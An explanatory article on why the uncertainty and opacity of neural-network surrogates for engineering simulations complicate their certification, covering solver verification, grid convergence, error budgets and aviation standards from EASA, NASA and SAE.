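# Why uncertainty and opacity hold back the certification of deep learning surrogates in engineering

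## What is a deep learning surrogate, and what would certifying one mean?

A deep learning surrogate is a neural network trained on the results of engineering simulations to predict the result of a new one in seconds or less. Manufacturers of aircraft and cars use surrogates to explore designs that would take far too long to simulate one by one. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. In civil aviation, authorities include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), writing on predictive maintenance for aircraft, describe the use of surrogates in industry as routine and add that developers are now preparing them for safety-critical applications, where certification becomes relevant. That move has proved hard, and average accuracy explains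 less of the difficulty than one might expect.

### What a solver does, and why engineers need thousands of runs

A surrogate stands in for a solver, a program that computes a physical result by numerically solving the governing equations. For air moving round a car, those are the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how mass and momentum balance at every point of the flow. For a crash, they are the equations of motion of bending metal. No one can solve either set by hand for a shape as intricate as a car. A flow solver therefore divides the surrounding air into small cells, sets up a balance of what enters and leaves each cell, and adjusts the pressures and velocities until all the balances hold. A finite element program similarly divides the sheet metal into small elements and computes, in tiny time steps, how each one pushes on its neighbours. Smaller cells generally bring the answer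 closer to the exact solution of the equations but require more computing.

These simulations take a lot of computation. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) used 300 to 500 million cells for each simulation of a research model of an airliner with its flaps and slats extended (slats are panels along a wing's leading edge). *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts one simulation of a whole race car at thousands of core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). The engineer usually wants only a few numbers from each run. The quantity of interest is the number on which the engineering decision rests: drag for the car, peak intrusion into the cabin for a crash, or, for a wing panel, the reserve factor (how far its strength exceeds the load it must carry).

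One run covers one shape under one set of conditions, but engineers usually need results for many. The airliner wing has eight adjustable settings, a deflection and a gap for each of its four flaps and slats. Trying only three values of each would take $3^8 = 6{,}561$ runs, and ten times as many to cover the ten angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) that Ashton and colleagues considered. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, use the established term "outer loop" for work in which an optimiser or a statistical analysis evaluates a model repeatedly.

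Safety rules can require the same repetition. The vapour in a fuel tank can ignite only within certain ranges of temperature and oxygen content, and EASA limits the share of time for which a fleet's tanks may be flammable to an average of 3%, or to the level of a conventional unheated aluminium wing tank if that is higher. Appendix N to the American rules for large aeroplanes, which CustomsMobile reproduces, prescribes a Monte Carlo analysis to calculate that average. The applicant simulates many flights, each with a randomly drawn ground temperature, cruise temperature and fuel flash point, and averages the results. The minimum is 10,000 flights, for which the computed average may not exceed 2.91%. The limit rises to 2.98% for 100,000 flights and to the full 3% for a million, because a larger sample gives a more reliable average. The FAA's own computer model for this calculation is the *Fuel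 Tank Flammability Assessment Method*. A manufacturer that wants to use a detailed physical simulation of its own tank system has to simulate just as many flights.

### How engineers make a surrogate

To make a surrogate, engineers first run a solver on designs and conditions spread evenly over the range of interest. Ashton and colleagues picked 180 combinations of the eight flap and slat settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal slices and takes one sample from each slice. They simulated every combination at ten angles of attack from 4° to 22°, for a total of 1,800 runs. For their main test, they trained networks on 1,260 of these runs and kept 360 out of training entirely.

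Training is a matter of fitting. Write $x$ for the input (the shape and the conditions), $S(x)$ for the solver's result and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training searches for values of $\theta$ that make the average error over the $N$ training runs small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - S(x_i)\rVert^2$$

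The exact measure of error varies from project to project, but it is typically an average over runs that already exist. Nothing in the formula concerns a shape that is absent from the sum. In the usual case the equations of the flow are absent as well. Jakeman and colleagues draw the contrast this way: traditional simulation is deductive, starting from conservation laws, while machine learning is inductive and picks up relationships from data, which need not be causal ones. (Some surrogates do bring the governing equations into the training objective. Thumiger and colleagues regard the purely data-driven route as the most practical for complicated industrial shapes.)

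The simplest surrogates predict one number, such as drag, from a few design settings. Current networks take in the whole shape, as a mesh or a cloud of points, and predict a field, meaning a value at every point of a surface or volume. In a crash surrogate, the field is the displacement of each point of the structure over time. The network in *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) predicts fields on and around a car. Its encoder starts from a coarse subset of points on the car's surface and, layer by layer, gathers detail from the full cloud through attention, an operation that computes how much each point should contribute to each feature in the network's description of the shape. Its decoder takes any location and predicts pressure and friction on the surface, or pressure and velocity in the surrounding air. The network has about 12.5 million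 parameters.

The engineer then computes the quantity of interest from the field. For the race car, Thumiger and colleagues' network returns pressure and friction at about 4.8 million surface points. To get the drag, the engineer multiplies these values by the area of the patch they act on, keeps the part of the force that points along the wind, and adds up the results over the car. This drag differed from the solver's by 0.6% on average.

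Nearly all the computing time goes into the solver runs. *CarBench* (2025) reports that its more than 8,000 car simulations took over three million CPU-hours, while each network took a few hundred GPU-hours or less to train. Small problems need much less solver time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) simulated 90 variants of a bumper beam at fifteen minutes each. Once a network is trained, its predictions take very little computation. Thumiger and colleagues swept the race car's rear diffuser, the upward slope at the back of the underbody, through its range of angles in seconds on a single GPU. They estimate that the same sweep with the solver would take tens of thousands of core-hours.

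### What happens to the prediction

How good a surrogate has to be depends on what people do with its output. Engineers most often use surrogates to screen designs. They run the network on many candidates, pick a few and put those through the solver, so an error may waste time or make them miss a good design, but it does not reach the product unexamined. Before the results of the diffuser study came in, Dallara, the race car maker that worked on it with IBM, set one error limit for quick exploration of concepts and a tighter one for replacing the solver in some phases of design. The network's drag error met the looser limit on all 20 parts of the car and the tighter one on 18.

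A surrogate must meet a higher standard when it supplies evidence that a product meets a rule. In the fuel tank case, it would replace the solver inside the Monte Carlo analysis. *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing, takes this approach and reports a speed-up of more than 10,000 times. With this substitution, any error in the surrogate carries directly into the number that the authority compares with the limit. The allowance of 0.09 percentage points at 10,000 flights depends only on the number of flights, so it covers only random sampling error. A surrogate that consistently underestimated the average by 0.1 percentage points would introduce an error larger than the allowance.

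Certification demands are highest when the network runs inside the product, for instance on board an aircraft, where it estimates the stress in a wing from sensor readings. There may be no engineer to catch a wrong output before it has consequences, and nobody can choose the operating conditions in advance.

Certification applies to the product, so "certifying a surrogate" is a loose phrase. The surrogate is either a tool that helps produce the evidence for certification or a component of the product. If nobody checks a tool's output by other means, the manufacturer needs tool qualification, which means showing that the software can be relied on in that role. A component has to meet the requirements that the design of the whole system places on it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this argument for a machine learning model (not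 a surrogate) in an autonomous cargo aircraft. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, in which redundant equipment and safety layers around the model limit the effect of its output.

### The vocabulary of trust in simulation

Engineers defined most of the relevant terms long before neural networks. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly and with known numerical error. An engineer might shrink the cells around a car and confirm that the computed drag converges. Validation means checking predictions against reality for the intended use. Ashton and colleagues, for example, compared the solver's lift, drag and pitching moment with wind tunnel measurements of the airliner in a landing configuration. They warn that the good agreement there does not establish the same accuracy for all 180 variants. Credibility is justified trust in a simulation's result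 for a stated decision, and it rests on verification, validation and uncertainty analysis together.

In machine learning, "validation" usually means measuring error on held-back data. For a surrogate, those data are more solver results, so it could match its solver perfectly and still inherit every error in the solver's predictions of how real air behaves.

Uncertainty comes in several kinds, which need different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variability in what is being predicted, so more data cannot remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of material properties that vary from one specimen to the next. Because of this variation, two bumpers from the same production line will not crumple identically. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge,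 such as when the training runs include only a few cars with a steep rear window, and more data could reduce it.

A solver that always returns the same answer for the same input has no random (aleatoric) scatter, but a surrogate trained on plenty of runs still makes errors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining error to model discrepancy, which arises because the surrogate does not reproduce every feature of the solver's result. On the race car's front splitter, for example, the surrogate reproduces a vortex but flattens the sharpest changes in pressure.

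Some surrogates predict an interval instead of a single number. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, and the intervals are calibrated if coverage matches the stated level. For example, if a surrogate gives calibrated 95% intervals for the drag of 100 cars, about 95 of the true values should fall inside them.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Cases that differ from the training data in this way are called out of distribution. Tangsali and colleagues deliberately created such a shift by training a surrogate on fastback cars and applying it to estates. The size of the shift in the input is a poor predictor of how much the error grows. Ashton and colleagues tested a network on larger flap and slat deflections than those in its training data, and its error in surface pressure stayed at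 4.6%. When they trained on low angles of attack and tested on high ones, where the air separates from the wing, the error was 49%. One defence is to declare an operational design domain, the range of inputs and conditions within which people may use the model. Thumiger and colleagues do something like this informally when they mark a diffuser angle of 4° as out of domain because they had no training runs near it.

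A model is opaque when a person cannot follow why it gives a particular output. If a solver predicts an odd pressure peak on a flap, an engineer can inspect the mesh cells there, refine them, or question the turbulence model. For the same peak from a surrogate, the engineer has several million parameters to inspect, none of which has a specific meaning.

A surrogate that is nearly always accurate can still be badly wrong on a single case without any warning. In the main test on the airliner wing, the better of the two networks had an average error in surface pressure of 4.5% over the 360 unseen cases, measured as the size of the difference from the solver's pressures relative to the pressures themselves. The error was below 3.4% in half of the cases and below 6.5% in nine out of ten. But for one combination of flap and slat settings, at an angle of attack of 14°, in the middle of the range,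 it was 45%. The network gave no error estimate with that prediction or any of the others. Running the solver would have exposed the mistake, but surrogates are used to avoid running it.

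## What makes a simulation credible, and what does a trained network lack?

A solver run can expose a surrogate's mistake only because engineers already have good reason to trust the solver. Aviation authorities have described the evidence behind that trust in some detail for aircraft structures. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) is a draft certification memorandum, a form of non-binding guidance, on using computer analysis to show that the structure of a large aeroplane meets the rules, including those on static strength, bird impact and crash landings. EASA put the draft out for consultation in July 2020, and its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* (17 December 2025) still lists it at "CRD review", the stage at which the agency works through the comments it received.

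### Checking the program

Discretisation error is the difference between a solver's result on a given mesh and the exact solution of the equations. For each numerical method, mathematicians can work out how fast this error should shrink as the cells get smaller. In a second-order method, for example, halving the cell size cuts the error to about a quarter.

To verify code, the developer picks a problem with a known solution, runs the program on finer and finer meshes, and compares the observed rate of convergence with the theoretical one. EASA counts this among the most rigorous tests available and expects the observed rate to equal or exceed the theoretical one. A misplaced factor in one term will usually lower the observed rate even when the answers look plausible.

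Few solutions are known for equations as complicated as Navier–Stokes, so developers manufacture them. Take a program that solves $-u''(x) = g(x)$ for $u$. The developer first chooses a solution, say $u(x) = \sin x$, and differentiates it twice to get $g(x) = \sin x$. Given this $g$, the program should return $\sin x$, with an error that falls at the right rate. The same method works for fluid flow, though the formula for $g$ is longer.

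EASA examines the compliance data that simulation software produces, rather than approving the software itself. Most applicants buy a widely used commercial package, and the agency expects the package's developer to have verified the code and to keep the records. An applicant that writes its own program must do both itself. In either case, the applicant should check after each new release that earlier results still hold.

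### Refining the mesh

Even a correct program gives a poor answer on a coarse mesh, so every analysis needs its own check, called solution verification. The standard method for flow simulations is to run the same case on successively finer grids and estimate the error from the trend in the results, as the NPARC Alliance describes in *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website.

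Suppose an engineer computes a car's drag coefficient on three grids, each with cells half as wide as the last. Halving the width in all three directions multiplies the number of cells by eight.

| Grid | Cells | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5 million | $f_3 = 0.3120$ |
| Medium | 40 million | $f_2 = 0.3030$ |
| Fine | 320 million | $f_1 = 0.3005$ |

The method assumes that the error is proportional to some power $p$ of the cell size $h$, so that $f(h) = f_0 + C h^p$, where $f_0$ is the value on an infinitely fine grid. That leaves three unknowns, $f_0$, $C$ and $p$, and the engineer has three results. Subtracting neighbouring results removes $f_0$, and dividing the differences removes $C$. What remains is the observed order:

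$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1}\right)}{\ln 2} = \frac{\ln(0.0090/0.0025)}{\ln 2} \approx 1.85$$

This is close to the theoretical order of 2. The extrapolated value follows:

$$f_0 \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2^p - 1} = 0.3005 - \frac{0.0025}{2.6} \approx 0.2995$$

The fine grid's drag coefficient is therefore about 0.0010, or 0.32%, too high. To turn this estimate into an error band, engineers use the Grid Convergence Index, which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective*. It multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, usually 1.25 when the order is calculated from three grids and 3 when there are only two grids and the engineer has to assume the order. Here the band is 0.40%, so the engineer would report a drag coefficient of 0.3005 ± 0.0012. The fit also predicts that a fourth grid, with cells half the width of the fine grid's, would give about 0.2998. Running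 that grid could prove the prediction wrong, but it would need about 2.6 billion cells.

Real cases often converge less neatly. Lockard, of NASA, cites a 1998 review that found steady Navier–Stokes solutions often need a grid error as small as 0.1% before the expected order appears. By that standard, an order of 1.85 at an error of 0.32% would be lucky. Salas and Atkins, in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals*, warn that judging the order from a total such as drag can give wrong values, because the error made in adding up the pressures mixes with the solver's own. According to MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study*, a guide for users of a research flow code, outputs that miss second-order convergence are rather common. Still, the engineer gets an error estimate for this car at this speed without knowing the true drag.

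### Comparing with tests

Refining the mesh brings a simulation's answer closer to the exact solution of its equations, but those equations may describe the real air or metal badly. Engineers need tests to find that out, and EASA describes a pyramid of them. At the bottom, engineers test and simulate many small samples of material. Further up, they move on to structural details and subcomponents, and at the top to a few large components or the whole aircraft. Comparing test and analysis at every level helps to isolate an unexpected result. Analysts should finish their calculations before they see the test data, so that nobody tunes the simulation to fit.

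EASA generally accepts a gap between simulation and test of ±5% for deformations and ±10% for stresses and strains. For head injury in a seat crash test, the largest computed value of the injury criterion should fall within 100 units of the largest measured value. EASA decides exceptions to any of these limits case by case.

The measured value and the solver's inputs are both uncertain. Suppose a panel deflects 100 mm in the test and 95 mm in the solver. If the measurement is uncertain by 1.5 mm, the material data by the equivalent of 2 mm and the mesh by 0.4 mm, and these uncertainties are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 2.5$ mm. The modelling error is then between about 2.5 and 7.5 mm. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses this kind of calculation in VVUQ 20, its standard for flow and heat transfer, which ASME (2026) summarises as considering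 the errors and uncertainties in both the solution and the data.

When the gap is too large, engineers may calibrate the model, adjusting its parameters to fit the tests better. EASA accepts this if further experiments justify the new values. It warns against "a blind attempt to improve the agreement", which can produce unrealistic parameters and a model that holds only for the tests it was fitted to. EASA's *Additional information and links* (2026), the notes to a conference talk, similarly states that if tests and analysis disagree, the applicant should identify the reasons and act on them.

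Agreement with tests also supports a model only for uses close to those tested. If a manufacturer raises the design weight of an approved aircraft, EASA may accept the existing model with little or no new testing. If the manufacturer replaces a metal part with a composite one and wants to predict a bird strike, it needs new tests and probably a new model. EASA mentions the option of a threshold, such as extra testing wherever the computed strain exceeds 80% of the allowable value. Much of this depends on engineering judgement, which the agency admits can lead to long discussions with applicants. *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a talk by EASA specialists Herman and Doeland, treats the gap between the range that tests cover and the range of intended use as a central question for composite structures.

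### How much evidence is enough

Standards require more evidence for a simulation of a wing's strength than for one of a bracket's weight, because an error would matter more. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which the agency first developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, rates each use of a simulation by the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, and by the simulation's influence on that decision. The influence ranges from negligible, where engineers have ample data from the real system, to controlling, where they have nothing else to go on. NASA expects full compliance where both ratings are high. It then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on each of eleven factors, including the origin of the data, verification, validation and the treatment of uncertainty.

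ASME applies the same principle to medical devices in VVUQ 40. Its March 2026 list of standards includes none specific to machine learning, although the trade magazine Machine Design reports that ASME is developing some.

The UK's Military Aviation Authority adapted NASA's scheme in Regulatory Article 5812 (RA 5812), *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*. Its worked example has four levels, from D, where applying a standard is optional, to A, where the applicant must meet the full standard and also make a separate safety argument. Level A applies when a model is the only basis for a decision that could kill someone if it were wrong, or the main basis for one that could kill several people. If this scheme covered the fuel tank analysis, a surrogate that supplied the flammability figure without supporting measurements would probably be in level A.

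One of the Authority's examples of extra evidence for level A concerns surrogates directly. The applicant could show that the original model can be reconstructed, to reasonable accuracy, "from the decompositions produced". This suits older reduced-order models. Such a model might write the pressure on a wing as a sum of ten fixed patterns out of a few hundred. Adding the missing patterns back recovers the original results, so the engineer can see what the reduced model left out. A neural network contains no such list of patterns, and it is unclear what would count as reconstructing the original model from it. The nearest equivalent is probably to check that the network reproduces the solver's outputs.

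RA 5812 also discourages applicants from building a model for low-influence decisions and later using it for more serious ones. A surrogate would naturally follow this path, first screening designs and later supplying evidence.

### Taking a network through the same steps

Suppose a manufacturer trains a surrogate on runs from a verified and validated solver, and wants the surrogate to have the same standing. Developers can test that the program running the network, which mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, does so correctly. But this test covers little of what matters, because the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights. In a flow solver, conservation of mass corresponds to particular lines of code, which a reviewer can read and a manufactured solution can test. No weight in an ordinary network corresponds to conservation of mass or to any other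 requirement. The developer can require the network to match the solver within some tolerance over some range, but usually checks this on a sample of cases.

Mesh refinement does not carry over to a trained network either. Training the network on finer solver runs brings its target closer to the exact solution, but the network will still not match that target exactly. In the drag example, the fine grid has a numerical error of 0.32%, so a surrogate that differs from the solver by 1% may be 1.3% from the exact solution. Halving the cell size again would cut the numerical error to about 0.09%, but the total error could still be up to 1.1%.

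It could also make matters worse, because finer runs cost more and the budget would cover fewer of them. If the solver's time step has to shrink with the cells, halving the cell size requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, or about sixteen times the computing. The money that paid for Ashton and colleagues' 1,260 training runs would then pay for about 79.

More training data is a closer counterpart to a finer mesh. A developer can train on 300, 600 and 1,200 runs and plot the error, which usually falls. But a practical network has no theoretical convergence rate to check the curve against, as a second-order solver does. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, but the proof only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The curve can also level off, as one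 would expect from the model discrepancy that Tangsali and colleagues describe.

Training also involves chance, because it starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order. Two networks that differ only in their starting weights can have nearly the same average error and still disagree about an individual design. Some methods use this disagreement to estimate uncertainty. By contrast, two engineers who run the same solver on the same mesh should get practically the same answer. Retraining a network is much like installing a new software release, so EASA's check on earlier results would apply every time.

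Training calibrates a network by adjusting millions of parameters solely to improve agreement with a set of results, which is close to what EASA warns against. When an engineer calibrates a structural model, a reviewer can at least check whether the fitted values are physically realistic. Aluminium has a stiffness of about 70 gigapascals, so a fitted value of 90 would be a sign that something else in the model is wrong. A network's weights can't be checked this way because they have no realistic values to compare them with. Developers guard against overfitting by testing on cases they held back, but this works only as far as those cases resemble the ones in use.

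Standards bodies have not ruled surrogates out despite these problems. In the handbook to its standard, NASA (2026) states that a surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limitations of the model it copies and adds its own, and that machine-learned surrogates for critical decisions face the same credibility review as other simulations. The evidence it suggests for an AI model includes enough training data to fit every parameter to the necessary confidence. It is hard to tell whether a surrogate with 12.5 million parameters has enough. Each solver run supplies millions of pressure values, but neighbouring values are nearly the same, and they all belong to one shape under one set of conditions.

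Engineers could study variation in a structure's materials and dimensions with a Monte Carlo analysis, as they do for fuel tanks. EASA notes that this remains mostly a research method, partly because it takes so many simulations, and that applicants normally rely on safety factors set by experience. A fast surrogate would help with this part of the evidence by making it practical to run that many simulations.

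### Adding up the two errors

Write $R$ for the real value, $S$ for the solver's result and $f$ for the surrogate's prediction. The total error has two parts:

$$R - f = (R - S) + (S - f)$$

The first bracket is the gap between reality and the solver, and the second is the gap between the solver and the surrogate. Suppose the panel's deflection in the test, 100 mm, is the real value. The solver gives 95 mm, just inside the accepted 5%. A surrogate that is 1% below the solver predicts 94.05 mm, which is about 6% below the real value and outside the accepted range. With this surrogate, the solver would have to be within about 4% of the real value to keep the prediction in range.

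If the surrogate errs on the high side instead, it predicts 95.95 mm, which is only about 4% from reality. It then looks more accurate than the solver it was trained on, but only because two errors happened to cancel, and they may not cancel on the next panel.

When developers report that a surrogate is accurate to 1%, they normally mean its average error against the solver over a test set. If the surrogate fell 8% below the solver's 95 mm on one panel, it would predict 87.4 mm, almost 13% from reality. There is also far less data on the solver's own error against reality. The airliner study had wind tunnel tests of one configuration for that error, and 360 solver cases for the surrogate's error against the solver.

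NASA's grading scheme lets a surrogate earn a validation grade by agreeing with a more detailed model, but only if that model meets the conditions for the same grade. A perfect copy of a solver with grade 2 would therefore get no more than grade 2 this way. NASA also requires a sound conceptual model, a description of the physics and assumptions behind the calculation, before any comparison with data can raise the grade above 1. A purely data-driven network has no such description of its own, so presumably the solver's would have to serve.

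### Solvers are fitted too

Supporters of surrogates can reply that the solver is also a calibrated approximation. Most industrial flow simulations represent the effect of small eddies with a turbulence model, a set of extra equations whose constants researchers have tuned to match simple experiments. The popular k–ε model has five such constants. EASA itself uses turbulence models as its example of epistemic uncertainty, and calls them an approximation because nobody yet fully understands turbulence.

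This is a good answer to anyone who rejects surrogates simply because they are fitted to data. Authorities already accept evidence from models with fitted parts, and refining the mesh cannot fix a turbulence model that is wrong for the flow. It also means that including physics in the code does not guarantee a small first bracket.

But the reply does not change the second bracket. The kind of fitting also differs. The five constants stay the same from one car to the next and have been used for a long time, so engineers know many of the flows for which they fail, such as air that separates from a steep surface. Whatever the constants are, the rest of the solver still enforces the balance of mass and momentum in every cell. Engineers can also estimate the numerical error of a particular run by refining its mesh, but no equivalent check exists for a network's prediction.

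The reply is strongest when the surrogate is trained to copy a better solver than the one it would replace. If a fast solver is 5% from reality and a slow one is 2%, a surrogate within 1% of the slow solver is at most about 3% from reality, so the manufacturer would do better to use the surrogate than the fast solver. This holds only for designs on which the surrogate is within that 1%.

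## What do certification authorities ask for?

Machine learning has caused far more problems for aviation's software rules than for its simulation rules, so the authorities have focused most of their AI work on software. As of early December 2026, that work consists of proposals, a draft standard and non-binding guidance. A surrogate used in a design office does not quite fit either set of rules.

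### The gap that the standards bodies named in 2021

Engineers who develop aircraft software first write down what the system must do. They break this into requirements for each piece of software, write the code and test it against those requirements. A reviewer can ask which requirement any line of code serves, and if it serves none, the team has to justify it or take it out. How much of this work the team must do depends on the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

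The engineering standards body SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), better known as AIR6988, assessed whether existing standards were compatible with how people develop machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides from the committee, summarises the mismatch. The existing standards assume that people design software for other people to read and audit, and that source code traces back to functional requirements. But people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model, and the details that training fills in do not trace back to any function.

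For a drag surrogate, this chain breaks just below the top requirement. The developer can easily write "Predict drag to within 2% of the solver for any saloon car in this range", but has no way to divide that requirement among the network's weights.

EASA asks for learning assurance, which moves the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data would perform adequately on unseen data. EASA also wanted to open the black box "as much as practicable", which is a much weaker requirement than tracing every output to its cause.

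### Where EASA's proposals stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that covers high-risk systems. They apply to AI that assists people or cooperates with them. The consultation closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had not yet responded to the comments as of September.

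The proposal is also only the first of two. It sets general standards, and the second will connect them to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described this two-stage plan when the first consultation opened, but in September Ryan still wrote of the second proposal as forthcoming. This matters for surrogates because the second proposal would show a manufacturer's design office how the general standards affect its work. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list approved design organisations among those affected.

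Alongside the rulemaking, EASA publishes concept papers to develop guidance before it makes rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or teams up with them. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. These additions matter little for a surrogate, which normally learns from a fixed set of solver runs and gives its results to an engineer.

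### What learning assurance would mean for a surrogate

The proposals cover data at length. According to EASA statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an organisation must define the operational domain of each AI system and show that its training, validation and test data represent that domain. It must also be able to trace the data, control their quality and keep the data sets independent.

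For a surrogate, each training example pairs a shape and a set of conditions with the solver's result. Controlling data quality therefore means showing that the solver's results are good, so all the evidence of the solver's credibility is also evidence about the data. Keeping the test data independent of the training data also takes care. If a manufacturer split the 1,800 airliner runs at random, the same wing would appear in training at one angle of attack and in the test at the next, so the test would be a poor measure of the network's accuracy on a wing absent from the training data.

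Generalisation means performing adequately on new cases from the declared domain. A robust model also keeps performing adequately when its inputs are slightly disturbed or unusual. For example, the network receives a car's surface as a cloud of points, and two engineers could sample the same car differently. A robust surrogate would return nearly the same drag for both samples.

Certification authorities rely heavily on the operational design domain (ODD) to make up for the missing link between requirements and behaviour. Proposed Issue 03 reportedly calls it a "proxy" for traceability. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on that paper's opening chapters, explains that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so the developer declares the conditions it is built for and contains the uncertainty within them.

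For the airliner wing, an engineer could declare a range for each of the eight flap and slat settings and one for the angle of attack. These ranges are easy to state and check, and they would have excluded the high angles at which a network trained on low ones had an error of 49%. They would not have excluded the 14° case, which was inside the range but had an error of 45%. The ODD is therefore quite a weak proxy, because it gives the engineer a good reason to reject predictions outside it but only a statistical reason to trust those inside. Defining an ODD for a car body is harder, because no short list of numbers captures everything about its shape that affects the air.

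EASA asks for less explainability than some of its critics want. EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-related uses such as those on board. Under EASA's approach, an engineer using a surrogate would need to know its purpose, assumptions and limits, but probably not how it arrived at each pressure value.

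EASA also currently rules out learning during operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. A design office that adds each month's solver runs to the training set would have to freeze a version of the model before using it for evidence, then take the next version through the change process.

EASA sets objectives that an applicant has to meet, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that it does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them. This is normal in aviation, where industry standards usually supply the methods, but the main standard for AI-based systems is late.

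### The standard that has not appeared

The committee behind AIR6988 has since been writing its successor, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and left about 1,800 comments to address. In August 2025, the committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish the standard in June 2026.

The standard missed its June date. Slides from that month by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, already give the end of 2026 as the new date. In October, Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, still described the standard as a draft. In early December, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, also listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December, so it could still meet the new date. The companion reports with supporting information and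 worked use cases are due on 30 June 2027. The committee had earlier planned the use cases for the second quarter of 2026.

Under the draft, the developer would follow two V-shaped processes. In an ordinary V, engineers go down one side from requirements to code and up the other through testing. In the draft, the first V covers the data and the trained model, and the second covers putting that model into software and hardware. The draft treats the model and its data processing as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent, so that the usual standards can still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

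The first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, as most surrogates do. It also stops at DAL C, the level for functions whose failure would have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives some support for this limit. It reports that developers have shown machine learning can fit conventional assurance up to DAL C for selected applications, such as classifying runway signs, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level. According to mefby's essay, Proposed Issue 03 would let a system that clearly makes flying safer drop one assurance level, within limits. If EASA keeps this provision, a few functions just above DAL C might qualify.

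The committee's slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. For a surrogate, the choice of performance measure then matters a great deal. A 5% limit on average error would have passed the airliner network, which averaged 4.5%, despite its 45% error in one case. A limit on the worst error seen, or on how often errors exceed 10%, would be more useful.

The delay probably matters less for surrogates than it seems, because the standard covers models built into aircraft and air traffic equipment, while most surrogates are used only during design.

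### The rule on tools

For those surrogates, the most important passage is in EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur. EASA writes that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output for something that affects safety without such verification, EASA thinks the organisation should qualify the tool, with more rigour where the risk is greater.

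This is a policy statement worded as recommendations, not yet a regulation. The idea is long established in airborne software, where a team must qualify a tool that replaces some of the team's own work if nobody verifies the tool's output. EASA would extend it to AI tools in general, with a filter specific to each branch of aviation.

Engineers who use a network only for screening would probably not need to qualify it. For example, they might run 5,000 flap settings through the network, pick the best five, and simulate those with the solver. Only the solver's results go into the certification file, so every number that supports the approval has evidence that doesn't depend on the network.

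Using a validated solver for the final stresses leaves a gap if the surrogate chooses which cases to run. An aircraft panel has to withstand thousands of combinations of manoeuvre, gust, weight and cabin pressure. Suppose engineers use the surrogate to find the ten worst combinations and run the solver only on those. The solver confirms that the panel survives these ten, but only the surrogate has identified them as the worst. The safety argument therefore still rests on an unchecked prediction, even though all the stresses in the file come from a validated solver.

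The fuel tank analysis fails the test more clearly. The manufacturer submits the surrogate's own average to the authority, and verifying it fully would mean running the solver on all 10,000 or more flights, which is the work the manufacturer wanted to avoid. Checking a few hundred flights is useful, but it is not full verification. The exemption is therefore least useful where a surrogate saves the most computing, and the manufacturer would have to qualify the tool.

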